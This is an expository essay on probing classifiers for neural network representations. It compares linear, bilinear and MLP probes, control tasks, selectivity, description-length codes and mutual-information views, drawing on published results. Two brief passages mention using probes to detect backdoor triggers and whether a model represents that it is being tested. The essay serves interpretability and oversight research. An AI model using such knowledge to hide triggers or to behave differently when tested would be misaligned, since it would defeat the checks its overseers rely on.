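# Matching a probe's architecture to the way a neural network reads its own representations

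## Probes, attention heads and what it means to read a representation

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property of an input from the internal activations of a larger neural network. The larger network's weights are frozen while the probe trains. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries at some point in its computation, such as whether the vectors inside a translation system separate nouns from verbs, or whether a language model's activations show that a hidden trigger has switched on harmful behaviour. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Within three years other groups had extended it to sentence vectors, recurrent networks and computer vision.

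A probe's results depend on its form. A linear probe and a deep one can produce different results from the same activations, as can a probe that takes one word at a time and one that takes two. The network's own components also take activations as input, and the architecture fixes the form in which each one does so. Matching a probe to the network means giving it the form of one of those components.

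### The readers inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer holds one vector for each token. This vector is the token's representation, written $h_i$ for token $i$. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

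Each layer changes the representations by adding to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer as two steps, in which an attention module computes an update and adds it to the vectors, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) does the same with the result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each component as "reading" from the running total and "writing" back to it, where "reading" just means multiplying by a matrix. In this sense, a reader is any component that takes a representation as input, and a transformer has only a few kinds.

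An attention head decides how much each token should draw on each other token. It multiplies $h_i$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and $h_j$ by a key matrix $W_K$, then takes the dot product of the two results:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. This is the query-key score. A softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into attention weights that are positive and sum to one:

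$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of its two inputs separately. If $h_i$ stays fixed, doubling $h_j$ doubles the score; doubling both quadruples it. The score need not be symmetric, because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are different matrices, so the score from a verb to its subject can be high even if the score from the subject to the verb is low. Many models also make the score depend on position. Rotary embeddings insert a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so each distance has its own bilinear form, while ALiBi keeps one form and subtracts a penalty that grows with distance (O'Desky, 2026, *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*).

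The same head has a second input path, which determines what moves once the weights have settled where it moves from. A value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$ act on each token's representation, and the head adds the weighted sum to token $i$:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j$$

With the weights held fixed, this path is linear in every representation it takes in.

An MLP layer processes each token separately. It computes $W_1 h_i + b_1$, which usually has about four times as many dimensions as $h_i$, then applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. At the top of the network, the model multiplies $h_i$ by the output matrix $W_U$. The product $W_U h_i$ contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

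The MLP and the output matrix each read one token's representation at a time. The value-output path also transforms tokens one by one before summing them. Only the query-key score compares tokens, two at a time, and the softmax then normalizes the scores across all the candidates. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that attention heads are the only components of a transformer with access to several tokens at once. A fact about the relation between two words can therefore enter the computation through a head's scores, or an earlier head can copy information from one word's representation into the other's, where a component that reads only one token can use it.

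Real models differ slightly from these formulas. Most apply layer normalisation before each reader. Elhage and colleagues show that almost all of it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, except the division by the vector's spread, which rescales each token by a different amount. Newer designs also change the readers. Llama 3, for instance, shares keys and values among several heads, and its MLP layers multiply together two projections of the same token.

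### How researchers train and score a probe

Belinkov describes probing with two functions. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output and produces representations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ along the way. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. The model might judge the sentiment of a review while the probe predicts each word's part of speech. In practice a researcher runs labelled texts through $f$, stores the representations and fits $g$ to them by ordinary supervised learning. A linear probe computes

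$$q(z \mid h) = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

which is the form of the network's output matrix, with new labels in place of the vocabulary. An MLP probe puts one or more nonlinear layers in between.

Because researchers can try many layers and probes, they need separate data to choose among them. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of language models for genomes, fits logistic regression, which is a linear probe, and an MLP with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, using several ways of condensing a sequence into one vector. When the study selects a configuration, it uses a held-back tenth of the training set, and it uses the test set only for the final score. It also reports the best result on the whole grid, but only to show how much performance varies with the configuration.

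The most common score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison, and Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. It can be compared, for example, with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, or with that of a probe trained on a randomised copy of the network. Such a probe often does well because even random features preserve much of the input. Another measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task with random labels.

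The other score is cross-entropy, which takes the probe's confidence into account. Over $N$ test examples it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{q(z_n \mid h_n)}$$

where $q(z_n \mid h_n)$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. With the logarithm in base 2 the unit is the bit. A probe that gives the correct label probability 1/2 pays one bit for that example, and one that gives it 1/4 pays two. Certainty costs nothing when it is right, but a probability of one in a thousand for the correct label costs almost ten bits. Subtracting the cross-entropy from the entropy of the labels, which is what a guesser who knows only their frequencies would pay, gives the number of bits that the probe gained from the representation. If the probe is the best member of some fixed family of functions, that gain is the family's V-information.

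### When two tokens agree

A small example shows how much the form of the probe can matter. Two tokens carry independent values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The label is whether the two values agree. They agree with probability $1/2$, so the label has one bit of entropy.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | Guess by its sign | $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
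| +1 | +1 | agree | +1 | agree | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | differ | −1 | differ | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | differ | −1 | differ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | agree | −3 | differ | +1 |

Logistic regression on the two values computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$ and converts the result into a probability of agreement. With all three parameters at zero, every pair gets probability 1/2 and a loss of one bit. Raising $w_1$ slightly lowers the loss on the first and third rows and raises it by the same amount on the second and last. The effects of changing $w_2$ or $b$ also cancel across the four rows. Since the loss is convex, a point where no small change lowers it is its minimum, so the best logistic regression can do is a loss of one bit per pair, which is a gain of zero.

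By contrast, a probe on the product $x_1 x_2$ gains 0.99 bits with a weight of 5, and the gain approaches one full bit as the weight grows.

Judged by accuracy, the linear probe looks better. The linear threshold in the table gets three of the four rows right, or 75%, and no linear threshold can do better, because the scores of the two agreeing pairs and the scores of the two differing pairs both add up to $2b$. That figure alone could mislead a reader into thinking that a linear probe had found most of the answer. Used as a logistic regression, the same weights have a loss of about 1.44 bits per pair, which is worse than a coin flip's, because they are confidently wrong on the last row. The logistic probe recovers zero bits because of its logistic form, not because the threshold's guesses are uninformative. A second model fitted to those yes-or-no guesses would recover about 0.31 bits, but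 this adds a nonlinear step, so the probe would no longer be linear.

An attention head computes the product directly in its query-key score. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ each pick out the coordinate that holds the token's value, the score between the two tokens is $w\,x_1 x_2$ for some scale $w$, and the second token's score with itself is always $w$. With $w = 2$ and only these two tokens in the text, the second token gives the first an attention weight of 0.5 when the values agree and about 0.02 when they differ. An MLP layer that takes either token alone cannot detect agreement, however large the layer is, because one value carries no information about whether the two agree.

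### Containing, extracting and using

The example separates three questions that are easily confused. The first is what information the representations contain. Shannon's mutual information measures this without limiting how complex the decoding may be, and here the pair of tokens contains one bit about agreement. The second is how much a given reader could extract if someone chose its weights for that purpose. Logistic regression on the two values could extract zero bits, while a query-key score could extract one. The third is what information the trained network relies on to produce its output. Its actual $W_Q$ and $W_K$ may ignore the relevant coordinate altogether, in which case the network doesn't use the bit even though a query-key score could extract it.

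A reader cannot extract more information than a representation contains, and, as Pimentel and colleagues note, it cannot use more than it could extract. The sizes of these gaps have to be measured. Early probing papers seldom distinguished between what a representation contains, what a reader can extract and what it uses. Belinkov finds that they use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely. Some papers also took a linear probe's success as a sign that the network used the feature. A representation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later component uses, which is one reason Barez and colleagues treat probing alone as evidence that a feature is present, not that the network uses it.

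Researchers test whether a network uses a property through interventions, in which they change a representation while the network is running and record what happens to the output. They might delete the direction that a probe has found, or overwrite part of the representation with the corresponding part from another input. If the output changes as expected for that property, that is evidence that the network depended on what they changed. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the property, because the network may have relied on another copy of the information. Imprecise edits can also destroy unrelated information and make an unused property look important.

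### Dependency trees and attachment scores

The main experiments on matched probes test for grammar, in the form of dependency trees. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to its head, the word it modifies or completes. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example *I prefer the morning flight through Denver*. The verb *prefer* is the root. *I* and *flight* depend on *prefer*; *the*, *morning* and *Denver* depend on *flight*; and *through* depends on *Denver*. The root has no head, every other word has exactly one, and a single path leads from the root to each word. The correct trees come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with analyses that people drew or corrected, or that a program converted from another style of annotation. The Universal Dependencies project alone has almost 200 treebanks in more than 100 languages.

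Trees suit this debate because each link relates two words, as agreement did in the toy example. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose predicted head is correct. The root is included, with an artificial starting node as its head. Some probes predict only how far apart words are in the tree, not the direction of the links. For these probes, Hewitt and Manning (2019) connect the words using the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total predicted distance, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They then report the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of undirected links that are correct.

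The two scores can differ on the same sentence. If a prediction attaches *through* to *flight* and *Denver* to *through*, as some grammarians would, two of the seven words have the wrong head and the UAS is 71%. UUAS ignores the direction of links, so the one between *through* and *Denver* still counts as correct, which makes five of the six links right and the score 83%. A UAS from one experiment is therefore not comparable with a UUAS from another.

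### The disagreement over probe design

Researchers disagree about which probe to use, and about whether to train one. Some want the simplest probe that works, usually a linear one, so that a high score reflects the representation and not what the probe has learned by itself. Others want the strongest probe available, because a weak one misses information that is there. Pimentel and colleagues propose giving the probe the same architecture as the component that takes the representation as input, then training it from scratch. Still others train no probe and instead examine the component's own weights, as Elhage and colleagues did with small transformers.

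## The case for simple probes, and how control tasks test them

The usual argument for linear probes starts at a network's last layer. In an ordinary classifier, that layer multiplies a vector by a matrix and applies a softmax, so the layers below it have to represent the answer in a form that a linear function can extract. Alain and Bengio (2016) built their method on this fact in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They describe a deep network as useful because its layers transform the data until a linear classifier can separate the classes, and a linear probe on each layer measures how separable the classes are at that layer.

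They came to this view because Shannon's measure of information gives an unhelpful answer. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so no layer can contain more information about the label than the input did. With $X$ for the input, $A_k$ for the activations of layer $k$ and $Y$ for the label,

$$H(Y \mid X) \le H(Y \mid A_1) \le H(Y \mid A_2) \le \cdots$$

where $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the label that an ideal decoder would still have after seeing $A$. On this measure extra layers never help. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hex dump of the same file: the dump contains the lion too, but nobody could find it there in time to run. They therefore proposed to treat information at a layer as its immediate suitability for a linear classifier.

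One of their experiments shows how much the two measures can differ. They took a 32-layer network with random, untrained weights and gave it 128-dimensional points from two classes that a linear function separates perfectly. Averaged over 100 such datasets, the probes' error rose from almost zero at the input towards 50%, or chance, at the last layer. In principle the network lost no information, since every layer was as wide as the input and its activation function has an inverse, but a linear classifier could not extract that information. In trained image classifiers, the error instead fell at almost every layer.

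Linear probes also have a practical advantage, because fitting one is a convex problem. Training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a high error means that no linear function does much better on the training data. Multi-layer probes don't have this guarantee. Alain and Bengio report that people often suggested multi-layer probes to them, but they thought it premature to use them.

The argument from the last layer strictly applies only to that layer. In the middle of a transformer, an attention head or an MLP layer reads the representation next, and the argument doesn't show whether these read linearly. Alain and Bengio report the steady improvement from layer to layer as an observation and describe it as an indirect consequence of the constraint at the last layer.

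Later authors worried instead that a flexible probe might learn the task itself. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema warned in 2018, in a passage that Belinkov quotes, that a complex probe may infer features that the network doesn't use. At the extreme, a large enough probe could act as a part-of-speech tagger, using the representation only to identify the words in the sentence. Its accuracy would then reflect the labelled data and the size of the probe.

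### How to build a control task

To test this worry, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the same probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising, and measured how well it did.

To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, the researcher draws one of the real task's 45 tags at random for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. Common tags are more likely to be drawn than rare ones. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, whatever the sentence. If *flight* draws the tag for past-tense verbs, it has that tag throughout the training and test data. The researcher then trains a new probe of the same form on these labels, with the same settings. Selectivity is the original probe's accuracy on the real tags minus the new probe's accuracy on the random ones.

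Grammatical information doesn't help a probe predict the random labels. To predict one correctly, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and map it to the tag memorized in training. It can do no better than chance on words that never occurred in training, which limits the control accuracy it can reach.

Dependency edges need a different control task, because the answer is a position in the sentence and sentences differ in length. The task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. If *the* gets the last-word rule, its correct head is always the last word of the sentence, such as *Denver* in *I prefer the morning flight through Denver*. In the real task, the correct answer is the word's actual head in the dependency tree. Hewitt and Liang leave out the root and score every other word separately, without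 requiring that the predictions form a tree.

Their simplest edge probe scores each candidate head $j$ for word $i$ with a single matrix $A$ and takes a softmax over the sentence:

$$q(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{h_j^\top A h_i}}{\sum_{j'} e^{h_{j'}^\top A h_i}}$$

This has the form of an attention head's query-key score, which one can rewrite as

$$s_{ij} = h_j^\top \left( \frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \right) h_i$$

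so that the bracket takes the place of $A$. The probe is looser than a head, however. The product $W_K^\top W_Q$ has a rank of at most $d_{\text{head}}$, usually far below the 1,000 that the default probe allowed. Hewitt and Liang chose the form for its simplicity, and it did not match any reader in the network they studied. That network was ELMo, a language model from 2018 made of two recurrent layers, with no attention heads at all.

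### What the probes scored on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. They compared linear probes for tags and bilinear probes for edges with MLPs that had one or two hidden layers (MLP-1 and MLP-2 below). The default settings gave the MLPs 1,000 units per hidden layer and used no regularisation. The middle rows add dropout, which randomly zeroes 40% of the probe's inputs and of the MLPs' hidden units at each training step. For the last rows, they chose the settings by hand with selectivity in mind.

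| Settings | Probe | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout | Linear / bilinear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dropout | MLP-1 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
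| Dropout | MLP-2 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Hand-picked | Linear / bilinear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Hand-picked | MLP-1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Hand-picked | MLP-2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

For tags, the result clearly favours the simple probe. The MLP beats it by only a tenth of a point on the real task but by more than 21 points on the random one. Almost all of the MLP's extra capacity goes into an ability that the real task doesn't seem to need.

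Some results complicate the case for simple probes. With default settings, MLP-1 beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance or memorising, and MLP-2 remains more accurate than the bilinear probe even with hand-picked settings. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot access some information about syntactic trees, so an MLP might sometimes be preferable. The bilinear probe also memorises, getting 82.4% of the random attachments right.

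Their running text makes the bilinear probe look better than this. They compare a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe with −0.7 for MLP-1 as if both came from the default settings, but the 16.7 comes from the run with dropout. Under default settings, the bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.6, so the gap is 7.3 points, not 17.4. They also state that the hand-picked settings beat dropout on selectivity in every case, but the bilinear probe scores 7.9 with those settings and 16.7 with dropout. Dropout therefore more than doubles the selectivity of the only probe shaped like an attention score, compared with either of the other settings.

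Dropout did little to raise the MLPs' selectivity, although it was the most popular way of constraining them at the time. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did raise selectivity for tags, lowering MLP-1's accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and 12 points on the control. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity for tags, but it badly hurt accuracy on edges.

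Hewitt and Liang also examined the probes' mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as *rental equipment*. The linear probe was better on names that end in *s*, such as *Environmental Systems Co.*, which the MLP often tagged as plural proper nouns. They suspect, but did not test, that the MLP picked up "plural" and "proper noun" as separate cues and combined them itself. If so, the probe would have built a feature that the representation lacks.

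### Which layer of ELMo is better at tags

Researchers often use probes to compare layers, but accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's first two layers in opposite orders. A linear part-of-speech probe reaches 97.2% accuracy with a selectivity of 26.0 on the first layer, and 96.6% with a selectivity of 31.4 on the second. Earlier studies had concluded from the accuracies that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest instead that accuracy is higher on the first layer because it is closer to the input, which makes it easier for probes to identify individual words and use them as a shortcut.

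They also probed a version of ELMo that kept the trained word vectors but had an untrained recurrent layer on top. The linear probe scored 96.3% on it, barely below its score on the second layer of the real model, with a selectivity of only 20.6. MLP-1 scored slightly higher on the untrained version than on the trained second layer, at 97.1% against 97.0%. Its accuracy alone would suggest that training the second layer had not helped with parts of speech.

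The reading is plausible, but the difference in selectivity is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Selectivity is higher on the second layer because control accuracy is six points lower there, at 65.2%, while real accuracy is only slightly lower. This shows that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, but not how much the tag probe on the first layer relied on it. The pattern also doesn't hold for the bilinear probe on edges, which is slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2) and five points more accurate there.

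### Charging a probe for its description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include a probe's complexity in its score. They imagine that Alice has representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe, the message length would be the probe's total cross-entropy on the labels. But Bob has no probe, so Alice must get one to him as well, and a complicated probe makes the message long even when its predictions are perfect.

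They compute the length of the message in two ways. The variational code pays for the weights openly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term measures in bits how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$. A weight adds more bits the more precisely its value has to be specified. Training minimises the sum, and with the $\alpha$ that Voita and Titov chose, it also removes neurons that add more bits to the first term than they save in the rest of the sum.

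The online code never sends weights. Alice sends the labels of the first 0.1% of the data at full price, which is $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that portion, and she uses hers to compress the labels up to 0.2%. They retrain on everything sent so far and go on to 0.4%, 0.8% and so forth until the data run out. If $t_1$ is the number of labels in the first portion and $t_s$ the number sent after portion $s$,

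$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_s}(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

where $\theta_s$ are the weights after training on the first $t_s$ examples. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples compresses nearly everything that follows, so a short message means that the labels were easy to learn from these representations.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tag task, starting with the two-layer, 1,000-unit MLP that had proved unselective. In the table, the number before each slash is for the real tags, and the number after it is for the control task. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before the model adds context.

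| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real tags and the random labels are less than six points apart, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, which makes sense because they depend only on the word, while real tags sometimes depend on context. Even there, the random labels need a longer code.

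The sizes of the pruned probes reflect the difference in bits. On layer 1, training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task. Hewitt and Liang had to find a small enough MLP by trial and error, whereas here training determined the size.

Description length was also steadier than accuracy. Across ten combinations of probe depth and width on layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random task in eight, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy.

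This still leaves open which of those layers is better. The real tags have a shorter description on layer 1, at 85 kilobits against 103 on layer 2, which favors layer 1, as accuracy did. But the reduction relative to random labels is larger on layer 2, which selectivity also favored. The first comparison is the relevant one for how easily a reader could get the tags, and the control task adds little to it. Description length also depends on the probe, as Belinkov notes, and the variational version depends on $\alpha$ too.

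### Objections to random labels

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. They point out that the best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label each word had in training and the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, and they question why this is desirable when memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. Control tasks also look little like natural language because they remove ambiguity, so that *love*, for example, is always a noun or always a verb.

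Hewitt and Liang could accept the point about the lookup table, since they designed the control task so that only memorising would solve it. The objection has more force against the inference that a probe's accuracy on real tags is suspect because the probe can memorise. A probe may have capacity that it doesn't use. Voita and Titov's pruned networks support this, at least for tags. Their probe started with 1,000 units per layer and a penalty on each, and it kept a few dozen for the real task.

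Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same errors on plural names. The MLP was the more accurate probe overall, so they think a researcher who wants to avoid misreading a representation should use an even better probe. They assume that probing estimates mutual information, and the strongest probe is best for that. Someone who wants to know what a limited reader could extract need not share that assumption.

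A probe's capacity to memorise clearly matters in some experiments. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probes language models for the effect of function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. On the task of naming an object's colour, an MLP probe on a Llama model had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time. The same probe reached 88.2% with random labels. Results on the five other models were similar, and without the random-label control all six would have looked like successes.

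Testing a probe only on words absent from its training data also prevents it from succeeding by memorising. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the number of times a character occurs in a word, splits its data this way and argues that this makes control tasks unnecessary. However, the split doesn't rule out shortcuts that carry over to new words, such as guessing the count from the word's length.

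*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) presents a more awkward case, in which the language model serves as its own probe. GPT-2 was given a sentence followed by the word in question and had to produce a symbol standing for the tag. Li and colleagues kept GPT-2's weights frozen and trained only a prefix, equivalent to 200 extra tokens in front of the text. They ran the same tasks on a GPT-2 with random weights.

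| Network | Probe | Tags | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2 | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2 | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the random network, prompting scores barely above the 12.58% that comes from always choosing the most common tag, while the MLP reaches 47.89%. Prompting is the best of the three probes by this test because it learns the least by itself, but it has the worst selectivity on the trained network because it gets 74.48% of the random labels right.

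Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. If that were true, a probe would score about the same on a control task whatever network it was applied to, but all three probes did much worse on the random network. Control accuracy therefore also depends on the representation, particularly on how easily words can be told apart in it. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this. Their untrained ELMo kept its trained word vectors, whereas the random GPT-2 had no trained weights, and the linear probe scored higher on the control task with the untrained ELMo (75.7%) than with the trained first layer (71.2%).

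The case is not a conclusive refutation, because a trained prefix alters the computation inside GPT-2 at every layer and so can draw on the network's own ability to learn associations. Li and colleagues admit that the prefix may learn part of the task. Its failure on the random network may only mean that a prefix cannot steer random computation. The point about control accuracy holds either way. Selectivity is safer for comparing two probes on one representation than for comparing two representations with one probe, because changing the representation also changes how easy it is to recognise words.

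### Control tasks for other shortcuts

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for properties of words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Much current probing concerns neither words nor grammar. Researchers have kept the principle but changed the shortcut they control for. For example, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probes for the statistics of two- and three-word sequences and, as a control, gives each sequence its own random label.

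A probe can also use position as a shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied each hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled each state by whether the second run gave the right answer, and trained linear probes to predict the label. Early states led to the right answer more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting where in the chain a state came from.

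They built two controls. One gives all states at a given position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relation between states and labels. They score the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. Over 25 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.84, the random-label control 0.62 and the shuffled control 0.55. The shuffled control is more informative because it measures how much this probe gained from the real relation between position and success, which was only 0.05 above chance.

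Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapts control tasks to probes that involve no training. Several groups have tried to detect whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. They average its activations over prompts that announce a test, subtract the average over ordinary prompts, and check how well the resulting direction separates new examples. This method fits no classifier, so there is no classifier capacity to control for. Noël instead rebuilt a published direction after randomly flipping the sign of the activation difference for each pair of prompts, which keeps the method the same but removes the direction's meaning. The published score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Across four models and two prompt formats, the meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of that score.

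Part of the problem was the test examples, whose two classes differ so much in wording that a classifier that counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.993. Random labels cannot reveal that kind of confound. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, therefore requires both a randomised-label task and a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets.

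### Selectivity and use

Hupkes and colleagues wanted simple probes because they might find the features that a network uses, but selectivity does not show whether a network uses a feature. Researchers measure it on stored activations, after the network has finished running, so the linear probe on ELMo would still have a selectivity of 26.0 if every later layer ignored parts of speech. Low selectivity does not show that a feature is unused, either. MLP-1's extra 3.3 points on dependency edges may come from nonlinear structure that ELMo's second layer depends on, and a selectivity of −0.7 is not evidence for or against this.

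*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) sorts controls by the problem each one addresses. Selectivity addresses a probe's capacity to memorise, and description length addresses the effort a probe needs to extract information. Neither addresses information that is easy to extract but that the network does not use. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy that deliberately produced such information. They trained models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

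## The case for the strongest possible probe

Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity because of a view about what probing measures. Pimentel and colleagues define probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a property. Write $T$ for the property, such as a word's part of speech, and $R$ for the word's representation. Then

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the property's entropy, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains of it for an ideal decoder that knows the true probabilities $p(t \mid r)$. Nobody knows those probabilities, so a researcher trains a probe $q(t \mid r)$ and measures its cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

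$$H_q(T \mid R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(t \mid r)}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p(t \mid r)}\right]}_{H(T \mid R)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The second part is a KL divergence, the extra bits that the probe pays because its probabilities are wrong. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe matches the true probabilities. Therefore

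$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H_q(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe's estimate of the mutual information is at or below the true value, and a lower cross-entropy brings the estimate closer to it. In the example of the two tokens that agree or differ, the true value is one bit, logistic regression gives an estimate of zero, and the probe on the product gives 0.99. A researcher who wants the mutual information should therefore train probes of every size and keep the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

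"Best" here means lowest cross-entropy, not highest accuracy. The bound holds for the average over all possible data, so an estimate from a finite test set can be slightly too high.

### Encoding a property and learning a task

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy". They define learning the task as bringing $q$ closer to $p$, which depends only on how the representation and the property are actually related. A probe that has learned everything it can has a cross-entropy of $H(T \mid R)$, the lowest possible for any probe. This limit also applies to a large probe that uses the representation only to identify the words and then tags them itself, because the representation contains the words' identities, which carry information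 about the tags.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy with the same equation, rearranged:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the representation is rich in information or because the KL divergence is small, and they identify the second case with a probe that has learned the task. They are right that a score alone doesn't separate the two. One representation may score better than another because its probe fits better. But a small KL divergence only reduces how much the probe underestimates mutual information, so it can't make a representation appear to contain information that isn't there. Hewitt and Liang's worry still applies in one respect, because a strong probe may do a lot of work to extract the information, and mutual information doesn't measure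 that work.

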